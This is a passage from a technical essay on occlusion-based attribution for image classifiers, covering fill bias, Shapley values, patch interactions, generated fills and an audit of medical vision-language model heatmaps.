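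They then trained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing and repeated the test. This time the network's own LIME ranking did better. LIME also works by hiding patches, so the training may have improved the maps, the test, or both, but in any case the black squares had hidden a real difference between the rankings.

### Removing a patch instead of replacing it

A vision transformer comes closer to providing f(x without p). It first turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete the token for patch p and run those layers on the others, which keep their positions, without using a fill. A convolutional network needs a fill because it slides its filters across a complete grid, where every place must have a value.

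Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and removed the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. ViT-S kept most of its original predictions even when large parts of the image were removed, and its predictions were not concentrated in a few labels. When a prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Training ViT-S with half of its tokens missing made little difference to its behaviour, which is good evidence that a shorter set of tokens was not an unfamiliar input for the ViT-S trained without missing tokens.

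Token removal explains only part of the difference in bias, however. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for both models, ViT-S was already much less biased than the ResNet. Removing tokens instead reduced its bias further.

A convolutional network can also process an occluded image without a fill. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) masks and pads the input of every layer so that the network uses only the visible regions. With up to half of the image missing, a ResNet-50 classified more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on intact pictures. Like the token method, this one has the drawback of requiring access to the model's internals, which ordinary occlusion does not need.

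A later test found much less benefit from removing patches inside a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied medical images with ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer. In one brain scan, hiding irrelevant patches changed the answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour remained in plain view. To measure the bias over a whole data set, they compared how often the network gives each label on intact and on occluded images:

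bias = Σ q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of intact images with the predicted label c, and q_c is the share of occluded images with that label. The result is zero if the shares are the same. If a network called half of the intact scans healthy but 80% of the occluded ones, the bias would be 0.19 (with natural logarithms). These are the results for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays:

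| Correction | Bias |
|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.170 |
| Blocking attention to the hidden patches | 0.150 |
| Average colour as the fill | 0.097 |
| Retraining with missing patches | 0.027 |
| Adjusting the logits afterwards (MCal) | 0.009 |

Blocking attention to a patch should have nearly the same effect as removing its token, yet here it achieved less than changing the colour did. The good result for ViT-S on ImageNet may therefore not hold for every transformer and data set.

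The measure has a weakness on medical data. A good classifier should answer "healthy" more often when occlusion hides the signs of disease, so some of the shift may be the correct response to lost evidence. This is less of a concern on ImageNet, because removing pieces of a photograph doesn't make "crossword puzzle" the right answer. The brain scan is also a clear case, because the tumour was still visible.

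MCal, Sridhar and colleagues' own method, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logits z with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the adjusted prediction for an occluded image matches the original prediction for the intact one. This corrects an overall lean towards one label, but a single-deletion test needs a correction that depends on which patch is missing. The constant b adds the same amount to the logit for every patch, so it can't change the order of the patches, and W mixes the labels' logits in the same proportions each time. MCal therefore has little means of detecting whether a square disturbs the network more near the dog's head than in the corner of the lawn.

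### How rankings change with the fill

Although we can't observe f(x without p), we can test how much a comparison depends on the fill. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) did this for incremental deletion in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They first graded the fills with a *reference-out-of-model-scope score* (R-OMS). To compute it, they start from the intact image, hide patches in a random order until all are hidden, and record the probability of the original label at each step. The score is the average of these probabilities over all steps and many orders.

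With a grey fill, removing one, two, three and four patches from the four-patch image might give "Pomeranian" probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.4. With a generated fill, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.6. Despite the name, a high score is good, because it means the model still responds to what remains of the original picture.

Blücher and colleagues use the probability of the original label because a network's highest probability can be misleading. A network may become very confident that a heavily occluded dog is a checkerboard, which raises its highest probability while the probability of "dog" stays low.

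The fill affected the score more than any other choice examined. It typically moved the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. Fills from a diffusion model, which generates content to match the surroundings, scored highest. Pieces cut from other training photographs scored poorly, although every pixel in them was natural. Presumably contradictory evidence, such as a piece of a duck in the middle of a dog, is worse for the network than no evidence.

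Two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture also responded very differently to occlusion. The standard network's confidence fell quickly as the average colour covered parts of the image. The other, trained with a more elaborate procedure that included many kinds of altered images, still gave the right label a high probability under heavy occlusion. Part of the difference between transformers and convolutional networks may therefore come from training.

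Blücher and colleagues then ranked six attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet images. They used 40 setups, made up of five fills, four numbers of patches and the two networks. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings. Removing the *least* important first, where a good map should keep the score high for as long as possible, produced 23. Here are the results for three of the methods in four cases:

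| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of training images | Most important | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient |
| Pieces of training images | Least important | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
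| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first or last depending on the setup, so anyone who wanted to promote it could choose a favorable setup and report the result honestly. With low-scoring fills, a random order even beat established methods. The fill doesn't account for all 17 or 23 rankings, since the setups also differ in the network and the number of patches.

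To solve this, they subtract the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve. A fill that ruins the image lowers both curves, so the subtraction cancels much of its effect. With this measure, the 40 setups produced seven distinct rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The subtraction works well for incremental deletion, but it can't be applied to the single-deletion test, which has no deletion order to reverse.

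The score rises when the network ignores the fill, as intended, but it also rises when the fill puts the evidence back. A generator that repainted a hidden dog perfectly would get an excellent score, even though the occlusion map made with it would be zero everywhere on the dog.

### What generated fills add

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, looked for a better fill after the simple ones had failed. They ran LIME on a photograph that Inception V3 labels "band-aid", using eight fills: black; the average colour of the hidden region, of the whole image or of the neighbouring regions; and four different median colours. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

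They give two reasons why LIME can fail in this way. The replacement colour may be close to the original, or the outline of the hidden region may reveal what was there. A band-aid is a plain, pale strip, so filling its outline with a similar colour may leave something that still looks like a band-aid. Square patches avoid the second problem because their outlines don't follow the object.

Lindl and colleagues propose an alternative called LILI, which fills the hidden regions using LaMa, an inpainting network trained to complete photographs with missing areas. With this fill, LIME ranked the band-aid first. That is encouraging, but we don't know for certain that the band-aid should rank first, because a classifier could recognise band-aids partly by the skin around them. Lindl and colleagues note that the gradients also point to the band-aid, which is some independent support.

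Over 100 photographs, LILI improved on ordinary LIME in a test that crops the image to the highlighted area and checks whether the classifier still recognises it. The average score fell from −1.625 to −1.816 (lower is better), a modest gain given how much the scores varied between images. Two runs on the same photograph agreed slightly less than with ordinary LIME, with a coefficient of 0.852 compared with 0.889, where 1 means complete agreement. An explanation using roughly 1,000 altered images took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4. At that rate, inpainting would add only about two seconds to an occlusion map with a 16 by 16 grid, though diffusion models need far more computation.

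The more serious problem is that the generator may restore what the researcher wanted to remove. In one photograph, the hidden region contained three rose hips, but a few of their pixels remained visible at the edge, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening the hidden area by up to eight pixels on each side, and the classifier's confidence then fell sharply. In ordinary patch occlusion, a square often cuts an object in half, so much more of the object stays visible and a margin of eight pixels may not be enough. A wider margin also hides parts of the neighbouring patches, so the score drop can no longer be attributed to one patch alone.

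Measures of how natural the images look can't detect this, because a generator that always restored the original would get the best score. One such measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of altered and real photographs, with lower values being better. Lindl and colleagues report distances of 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for flat colours and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older inpainting network, so a generated fill isn't always more natural than a flat colour.

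What a generator fills in also depends on its training data. *IBO* (Afshar, Hashembeiki et al., 2024) fills hidden areas in microscope images of lymph nodes using a diffusion model trained only on tissue without cancer, so the filled area shows healthy tissue whatever was there before. This suits the question of whether the classifier would still report cancer if the area were healthy. A generator trained on all the slides might instead continue the surrounding tumour into the gap, and the score would hardly fall. Both images would look realistic, but the two occlusion maps would assign the area different importance.

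Generators can also leave traces. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, warn that a reader may blame the model for distortions that come from an auxiliary network, such as a decoder that slightly blurs everything. They recommend a control image that went through a similar auxiliary network without involving the classifier. Someone using generated fills could run a similar check by repainting patches of plain background and seeing whether the score changes.

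Still, Blücher and colleagues found that, on a vision transformer, the diffusion fill and token removal had almost the same effect on both the probability of the original label and the activations inside the network. The two procedures have little in common, so their agreement is some evidence that both come close to f(x without p), at least on average.

### One image, many repeatable maps

Occlusion is deterministic only when its settings, including the fill and the grid position, are fixed. A grid of 16 by 16-pixel patches can start at 256 positions, and setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength gives eight fill colours. Together, these choices give 2,048 repeatable occlusion maps for one photograph and one network.

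A researcher who covers patches only with grey squares won't see how much the grey itself affects the map. Repeating the measurement won't reveal this, and neither will adding more photographs if the grey disturbs the network in the same way each time. LIME's sampling error is easier to notice because a second run gives a different map.

Jain and colleagues tried those eight colours with LIME. For each pair of colours, they counted how many of the top patches the two maps had in common. On the ResNet-50, the overlap was hardly higher than between random maps. Some of this disagreement is probably LIME's sampling error, and LIME hides many patches at once, so occlusion maps made with different colours should agree better. Shapley values were less sensitive to the fill in one test. When Blücher and colleagues graded them with a fill that extends the surrounding colours into the gap, Shapley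 values computed with the same fill scored 0.47 and those computed with the average colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best method that does not hide patches, scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked above it with either fill.

The single-deletion test measures correlation with one of many possible occlusion maps, since the map depends on the fill. If Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients by 0.03 with grey squares, the lead could disappear with black ones. A cautious researcher would repeat the comparison with several fills, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did on a small scale in their chest X-ray audit, and claim a winner only if the ranking stays the same.

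### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct comparison is still lacking between an ordinary network and one trained with missing patches, using maps made by hiding one patch at a time. The holes in the second network's training images should have several different fills, chosen at random, because if they were all black, grey squares and noise would still be unfamiliar. One would then make an occlusion map of each photograph with each fill for both networks, measure how well the maps agree across fills, and check whether the ranking of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the other methods stays the same.

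If the maps agreed well on the fine-tuned network but poorly on the ordinary one, that would suggest that unfamiliar images account for much of an ordinary score drop. If they agreed well on both, the objection would matter much less for single patches than for incremental deletion. If they disagreed even on the fine-tuned network, unfamiliar images could not be the whole problem, and the next question would be which fills leave evidence behind. Hesse and colleagues found stable rankings across fills on the fine-tuned network, but the ordinary one still has to be tested.

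With 16 patches, four fills and 1,000 photographs, that half of the experiment would require 65,000 runs of the ordinary network. At the speed Jain and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on a single older graphics card, the runs themselves would take about 20 seconds.

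## Does hiding one patch at a time find redundant and combined evidence?

Even if the fill were perfect and a score drop measured only lost evidence, the occlusion map could misrepresent what the model uses. Each drop is measured with every other patch visible, but a patch may matter only when another one is missing, or only when another one is present.

For example, two models might each use only two patches, A and B. The first recognises dogs, and each patch shows a dog's face, so either face is enough for a score of 5. The second recognises bicycles and needs both wheels, one in each patch.

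| Visible patches | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 |
| A only | 5 | 0 |
| B only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, hiding either A or B alone leaves the score at 5. The occlusion map therefore assigns 0 to both patches, even though hiding them together lowers the score to 0. In the second model, hiding either patch lowers the score from 5 to 0, so the two drops add up to 10, twice the original score.

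A patch's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the patches could be revealed. Here there are two orders. In the first model, whichever patch is revealed first raises the score by 5 and the other adds nothing. In the second model, the patch revealed first adds nothing and the other adds 5. Each patch therefore has a Shapley value of 2.5 in both models, and the two values add up to 5.

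Suppose a researcher uses occlusion to grade a map that gives A and B 2.5 each, their exact Shapley values in the first model. Let the image have two more patches, C and D, which add 0.2 and 0.1 to the score whatever else is visible, so that occlusion can rank the patches. Occlusion ranks C first, then D, with A and B tied for last. The researcher's map has A and B tied for first, followed by C and D. The rank correlation is −0.78, so the map would score badly even though its Shapley values are exact. If C and D added nothing, all four drops would be 0 and the correlation would be undefined, because Spearman's formula for tied ranks divides by the spread of the ranks, which would be 0. Leaving such images out of the average would remove the cases in which the evidence is most redundant.

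The second model causes less trouble because both maps rank A and B first and correlate perfectly. But double counting can also change a ranking. If a fifth patch added 3 points by itself, occlusion would rank it below A and B, while Shapley values would rank it above them.

Integrated gradients can produce the 2.5s. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, and integrated gradients gives each input half. If the bicycle model's score varies smoothly as the patches fade in, it is five times this product, so each patch gets 2.5. The corresponding formula for the dog model is 5(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂), and integrated gradients again gives each patch 2.5. Input times gradient uses only the gradient at the intact image and gives 0 and 0 for the dogs and 5 and 5 for the bicycle, as occlusion does. A single-deletion test on these models would therefore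 rank input times gradient above integrated gradients, because input times gradient treats shared evidence the same way occlusion does.

### One term of an average

For an image with n patches, the Shapley value of patch p is

φ(p) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S and p visible) − f(only S visible)]

The sum runs over every set S of patches other than p, |S| is the number of patches in S, and f is the model's score. Occlusion measures the term in which S contains all the other patches. That term has weight (n − 1)!/n!, or 1/n, which is 1/2 with two patches, 1/16 with 16 and 1/256 with 256. The term for revealing only p in a completely filled image has the same weight. With two patches there are no other terms, so the Shapley value of A is the average of the score drop from hiding A in the original image and the score gain from revealing A in a completely filled one.

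Sarpong and Commey claim that this single term is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside. The dog model is a counterexample. If one coin toss decides whether a dog appears in A and a separate toss decides whether one appears in B, the two patches are statistically independent. But in a photograph with both dogs, the drop for A is still 0 and its Shapley value is still 2.5.

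The claim still fails when the hidden patches are filled with content from other photographs. The reference is then the average score across photographs instead of the score of a blank image. That average is 3.75, because three in four photographs contain at least one dog. The Shapley value of A becomes half of 5 − 3.75, or 0.625. The drop from hiding A is still 0, because B shows a dog whatever fills A.

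Independence means it doesn't matter whether the replacement content is chosen based on the visible patches, but the model can still combine the patches in any way. Occlusion equals the Shapley value only if the effects that A shares with other patches are absent or happen to cancel.

### Separating single and shared effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, turn this condition into a formula. They split the model's score into the score of the reference image, an independent effect for each input and an *interaction* for each group of inputs. An interaction is an effect on the score that depends on the whole group and cannot be divided into separate effects. For a pair it is

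J(A, B) = f(A and B visible) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

In the bicycle model, neither wheel has an independent effect and the interaction is 5. In the dog model, each face has an independent effect of 5 and the interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5. Redundant evidence thus produces a negative interaction, which corrects for counting that evidence twice.

The theorems then take a simple form, if we treat each patch as one input:

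- score drop of A = independent effect of A + every interaction that involves A
- Shapley value of A = independent effect of A + its equal share of every interaction that involves A

For the dogs, the drop is 5 − 5 = 0 and the Shapley value is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Each drop includes the whole interaction, so an interaction among three patches is counted three times in the map. Deng and colleagues give the example of a scene classifier recognising a study. A book adds 3 points by itself, and a desk, a lamp and the book together add another 2. Occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, a total of 9 for a scene that scores 5. The Shapley values are about 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67.

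The decomposition does not depend on the network being smooth, although its derivation uses Taylor series, which require smoothness. Deng and colleagues prove that their interactions equal the Harsanyi dividend, an older quantity from game theory that can be computed from the scores of masked images alone. Computing it for 16 patches takes 65,536 images.

They also object to how occlusion treats individual pixels. For example, a patch might contain a dog's eye and some grass, and the network might respond to the eye together with a nose in another patch. Covering the first patch removes the eye and with it the eye-nose interaction. Occlusion assigns the resulting drop to every pixel in the patch, so the grass gets credit for an interaction it isn't part of. This breaks a rule that Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) had already proposed in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting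 Attribution Methods*, that an interaction should be credited only to the features involved in it.

The objection is valid for a heatmap that someone reads pixel by pixel. It is much weaker against the single-deletion test, which adds up the other method's values within each patch, regardless of which pixel was responsible. The double counting remains, but it is a fault only in a map whose values should add up to the score, and occlusion's values need not do so. Even a method that satisfies all of the 2023 paper's principles may not be ideal, according to the paper.

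Its experiments don't show how large these interactions are in practice. On a small network for handwritten digits, formulas with only first- and second-order terms reproduced occlusion's values with an average error of about 2.5%. But the reference image was the digit with some random noise added, which is much closer to the original than a digit with a grey square on it. Larger changes to an image could involve more interactions among many pixels.

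### Patch size decides what counts as shared

A larger patch can solve the problem in the dog model. If one patch covers both faces, the drop is 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. Because the interaction lies inside the patch, the map counts it once. The same patch size also gives 5 for the bicycle. So how many interactions occlusion counts more than once depends on where the researcher draws the grid.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) also argue, in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, that removing single pixels is not enough, because an object is still easy to identify when one pixel is missing. A patch works better because it removes several pixels that may form one feature. A pixel on a dog's ear has hundreds of neighbours with nearly the same information, so removing it alone will barely lower the network's score, even if the network depends heavily on the ear.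 This redundancy helps explain why the maps that Ancona and colleagues made with small squares failed to concentrate on the main subject.

With larger patches, the map no longer shows which part of a patch mattered, and it captures redundancy only between places that are close together. If the two dogs stand at opposite edges of the photograph, a square that hides both will hide most of the picture. One could hide irregular groups of patches instead, but somebody has to choose the groups, and even 16 patches form 120 pairs and 560 triples. Khakzar and colleagues call testing every combination infeasible.

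They instead remove neurons inside the network, because one neuron responds to many pixels together. But to keep the computation manageable, they score each neuron as if it were the only one removed. Two neurons that duplicate each other could then both seem unnecessary, just as the two dogs do.

### Removing several features at once

Ancona and colleagues measured how badly single drops predict the effect of a larger deletion, using a property they call *Sensitivity-n*. A map has this property if, for every set of n features, its values for those features add up to the change in the score when all n are missing. Occlusion of single features satisfies it for n = 1 by definition, and integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features.

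The two-patch models show why a map can't generally do both:

| Model and deletion | Actual drop | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, hide A | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Dogs, hide A and B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bicycle, hide A | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bicycle, hide A and B | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Occlusion correctly predicts the effect of deleting any one patch but is wrong about both deletions of two patches, while the reverse is true of Shapley values. A map gives each patch one number, which can't describe both the effect of removing that patch alone and its effect when removed with others, unless the model simply adds up the evidence from each patch.

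Ancona and colleagues tested networks for digits, small colour pictures, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. For each input, they removed random sets of n features, with n ranging from one to about 80% of the features and 100 sets for each value of n. They correlated the actual changes in the score with the changes predicted from the attribution map, then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per data set. Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though with simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. They recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for capturing effects that many features produce together.

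The steady fall is good evidence that single drops become less informative as deletions grow. It is less clear how far this applies to patches, because these deletions were random sets of scattered pixels or words. A dog is still recognisable after losing a tenth of its pixels at random, but not after one patch hides its head. The larger deletions also produce very unfamiliar images, so part of the mismatch may come from the fill.

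### When single drops are enough

BagNet, which scored 0.797 in Hesse and colleagues' comparison, avoids most interactions between patches because it averages logits computed separately for 33-by-33-pixel pieces of the image. A wheel on the left can't change how the network scores a wheel on the right, because no piece contains both. If hiding one patch lowers the logit by 2 and hiding a distant one lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by 3, so occlusion and Shapley values agree for such patches.

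Patches that touch are an exception, because a piece can straddle the border between them and the network may combine information from both sides. Interactions in BagNet therefore span at most 33 pixels, and a patch much wider than that contains most of them.

The additivity holds for logits but not for probabilities. Suppose a label's logit is 10 higher than that of the only other label, and two patches contribute 5 each to the difference. The label's probability is 0.99995 with both patches visible, 0.993 with one and 0.5 with neither. Hiding one patch lowers the probability by less than 0.01, but hiding both lowers it by about 0.5. In probabilities, a network that only adds up its evidence looks like the dog model. An audit that records probabilities for confident predictions will therefore find redundancy that the logits would not show.

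Ordinary convolutional networks and transformers have no such guarantee, since their later layers combine information from the whole picture.

### The objection from vision transformers

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, argue that hiding parts of the input can be a poor proxy for patch importance in vision transformers. Hiding a patch underestimates its importance when other patches hold similar evidence. Revealing a single patch in a blank image also works poorly, they say, because the patch lacks the context in which the network normally interprets it. A transformer builds up evidence as patches exchange information across layers, and neither procedure reproduces the result of that exchange.

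Their method, CAAP, leaves the photograph intact and intervenes inside the network:

1. Run the transformer on the photograph and on a blank image, and store the activations of both.
2. Choose a patch and copy its activations from the photograph into the blank run, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way up.
3. Record the score for the label, and repeat for every patch.

Izadi and colleagues stop before the last third of the layers because they found that patches attend mostly to the rest of their own object in the middle layers and increasingly to the background in later ones. They also copy the eight neighbouring patches because copying a single patch often transferred too little information.

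They compared CAAP with nine other methods on ImageNet. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, in percentage points, so higher is better:

| Transformer | CAAP | Best of the other nine | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 30.4 |

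The reported errors are around one point, so the lead on the first three networks is substantial. Changing the blank image from white to black, noise or the average colour made little difference to these scores, which is an advantage over methods that depend heavily on the fill.

The results are only indirect evidence against occlusion. Plain occlusion isn't one of the nine methods, so the table doesn't show how much worse it would have done. Both curves also come from altering the image's pixels, the kind of intervention the paper criticises. Izadi and colleagues could answer that cumulative deletion eventually removes all the redundant patches, while occlusion never removes more than one. That distinction is fair, but the deletion curve still relies on many unfamiliar images.

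In the two-patch models, CAAP should do better with the dogs, giving both a high value, because the activations for one face are enough to produce the label in a blank image. It might struggle with the bicycle, where A's score depends on how much information the patches have already exchanged. If the activations at A contain nothing about the other wheel, A will score close to 0. If they contain information about it, A may score highly partly because of what is in B. Each value is also harder to interpret because it describes a block of nine patches, including the copied neighbours. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP does not completely model interactions between patches.

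### Is a drop of zero a mistake?

One can reply to these criticisms that occlusion correctly answers a legitimate question, which is how the output changes when one patch is missing. If an image shows two dogs and one is hidden, the output doesn't change. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnosis would stay the same without the lettering in the corner of an X-ray needs exactly this measurement, and an average over thousands of other deletions would not help.

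The model may be able to diagnose the disease from either the lungs or the lettering. This X-ray has both, so hiding the letters has no effect, but on the next one the model might report the disease from the letters alone. The zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the lettering. An auditor looking for such shortcuts needs to know what effect the patch can have when other evidence is missing, which a single drop doesn't measure.

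However, Shapley values aren't clearly the better reference. They give 2.5 to every patch in both two-patch models, so a reader can't tell from them whether either patch is enough or both are necessary. Occlusion does distinguish the two models, because hiding one patch lowers the output by 0 when either is enough and by 5 when both are necessary. This makes occlusion more useful for finding which patches are necessary for the prediction.

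They also require far more computation. With 16 patches, sampling even 100 random orders takes about 1,500 runs of the model, compared with 17 for occlusion, and the estimate for each dog would have a standard error of 0.25.

Shapley values also depend on what fills the hidden patches, so a researcher who switches from occlusion to SHAP still has to choose a fill. The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every possible number of visible patches, so on average about half of the image is missing, the point at which Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 began to classify images as crosswords and mazes. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over how to choose the replacements. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring the visible features, on causal grounds, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The two approaches can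 produce quite different Shapley values.

### Testing a particular model

Whether single drops are good enough is something one can measure for a given model and set of images. The simplest check compares pairs of patches with their separate drops:

excess = drop with both hidden − drop for A − drop for B

The excess is 5 for the dogs, −5 for the bicycle and 0 for a model that adds up its evidence. In the earlier four-patch example, the excess for A and B is 3.4 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the two patches are partly redundant.

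Hiding patches in pairs can miss redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three dogs is enough for the label, every single drop and every paired drop is 0, and the score falls only when all three dogs are hidden. Randomly deleting half the patches can reveal this redundancy. With 16 patches, such a deletion hides any given trio one time in ten, so 200 deletions would hide all three dogs about 20 times. One would then predict the drop from each large deletion by summing the single drops, as Ancona and colleagues did, and check whether adding the excesses of the pairs improves the prediction.

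The test also needs a second way to fill the hidden patches, because two grey squares might disturb the network by more or less than twice as much as one. If an excess appears with grey squares but not with generated content, the squares themselves probably caused it.

If the excesses are small and the single drops predict the large deletions well, the occlusion map is an adequate summary of that model's behaviour on those images. Large excesses between neighbouring patches are a reason to use bigger patches. If they occur between distant patches, no grid will fix the map, and methods will score worse on a single-deletion test for finding evidence that occlusion cannot detect. With 16 patches, testing the intact image, the single deletions, all 120 pairs and 200 random halves takes 337 runs per photograph for each fill.

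## What does a high or low correlation with occlusion show?

A coefficient such as 0.2 or −0.1 from the single-deletion test could have several causes, even when the fill is good and the score drops from deleting single patches describe the model well. The most detailed recent example is Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Developers often present these models' attention heatmaps as explanations, and the audit tested whether the heatmaps mark the parts of a chest X-ray that determine the answer.

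### The chest X-ray audit

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested three versions of MedGemma: the original, one fine-tuned in five of its layers, and one fine-tuned in all 34. The fine-tuning was meant to keep the answer from changing when someone rewords the question. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists have drawn boxes around the findings.

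For each X-ray, they asked a yes-or-no question, covered each patch in turn with mid-grey and recorded how far the answer margin fell. They computed the rank correlation between these drops and the attention values for each X-ray, then averaged the correlations. They calculated 95% intervals with a bootstrap, recomputing the average on 2,000 random resamples of the X-rays.

| Model | Correlation of attention with signed drops | 95% interval |
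|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
| MedGemma, fully fine-tuned | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 |

The paper also compared six attribution methods with the *absolute* drops. For the original MedGemma, attention's correlation fell to −0.263. The correlation was −0.257 for attention rollout, −0.243 for attention multiplied by its gradient, −0.276 for integrated gradients, −0.059 for Winsor-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and +0.010 for RISE. RISE's maps were almost uniform because the models barely responded to random masks, and raising the number of masks from 320 to 1,500 did not change that.

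Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the heatmaps are "reassuring but not faithful".

### What a coefficient of −0.098 means

The intervals are narrow because they describe an average over hundreds of X-rays, but the correlation varies much more between single X-rays. For the original MedGemma, an interval of ±0.023 from 474 X-rays implies a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, about a third of these X-rays have a positive correlation. The attention map is therefore a poor guide to the occlusion map, and swapping its high and low values wouldn't make it a good one.

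*Sink tokens*, image patches that receive a lot of attention whatever the question is, could plausibly explain why the correlations are more negative against absolute drops than against signed drops. *AnswerMap* (2026), which tests attention and other maps on general-purpose models, attributes attention's poor results to these tokens. If MedGemma's sinks lie in parts of the X-ray that don't affect the answer, attention puts patches with no effect first. Those patches rank in the middle by signed drops but last by absolute drops, so attention should disagree more with the absolute ranking.

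Integrated gradients uses no attention weights, so attention sinks don't obviously explain its correlation of −0.276. A mismatch between its reference image and the grey patches used for occlusion might explain it. If the reference image was black, integrated gradients would give the dark areas of an X-ray values near zero, as with the black crow in the earlier example, even though covering those areas with mid-grey changes them a lot.

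Sarpong and Commey recommend three checks before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. The first is whether both methods explain the same output over the same regions, the second is whether they use the same reference and the same notion of a missing feature, and the third is how much sampling error each has. The test of RISE with 1,500 masks addresses the third.

Sadanandan and Behzadan checked other fills for the occlusion map and found no positive correlation with any of them. (This can't include LLaVA-RAD, whose correlation is positive with grey.) This is useful evidence that the negative sign is not just an effect of the grey squares. But they report the check in one sentence, without the coefficients, and conclude that their reported value is a lower bound. That doesn't follow, because correlations of −0.02 and −0.30 with other fills would also fit "no positive correlation".

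The sign changed on VinDr-CXR, another collection with radiologists' boxes, where the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. Sadanandan and Behzadan call these values near zero, but they count the −0.050 from PadChest as a negative correlation, although its magnitude is no larger. They could not have predicted the change from the bootstrap, which estimates how much the average would vary with other X-rays from PadChest. VinDr-CXR has different patients, scanners and questions.

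They reasonably take the changing sign as a further reason not to trust the heatmaps. Together, the two data sets support the claim that MedGemma's attention is a poor guide to which patches affect its answer, but not the claim that its attention generally goes to the least important patches.

### Agreement between two nearly empty maps

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the PadChest table, but Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that this isn't evidence of a good explanation. In earlier work, they found that the model gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Since the model hardly uses the image, occlusion can't reveal much about how it does so.

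A rank correlation with occlusion ignores the size of the drops in the answer margin. Suppose that hiding four patches one at a time lowers the margin by 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and that their attention weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation is 1, even though none of the patches has any practical effect on the answer. It would also be 1 if the drops were a thousand times as large.

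The other figure in their argument, LLaVA-RAD's "causal mass" of 0.005, is less convincing. They describe it as close to zero, but it is the share of the occlusion map inside the radiologist's box, so it measures where the drops are, not how large they are. A model that relied heavily on the lettering in the corner of the X-ray could have the same value. Reporting the size of the drops, for example the median of the largest drop in each X-ray, would show whether the map is nearly empty.

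Noise alone doesn't explain the +0.137 either. If the drops were random, the correlations would average about zero over 637 X-rays, but the interval excludes zero. The two maps must share some pattern. That pattern could be as simple as lower values along the dark edges of the picture, where there is nothing to see.

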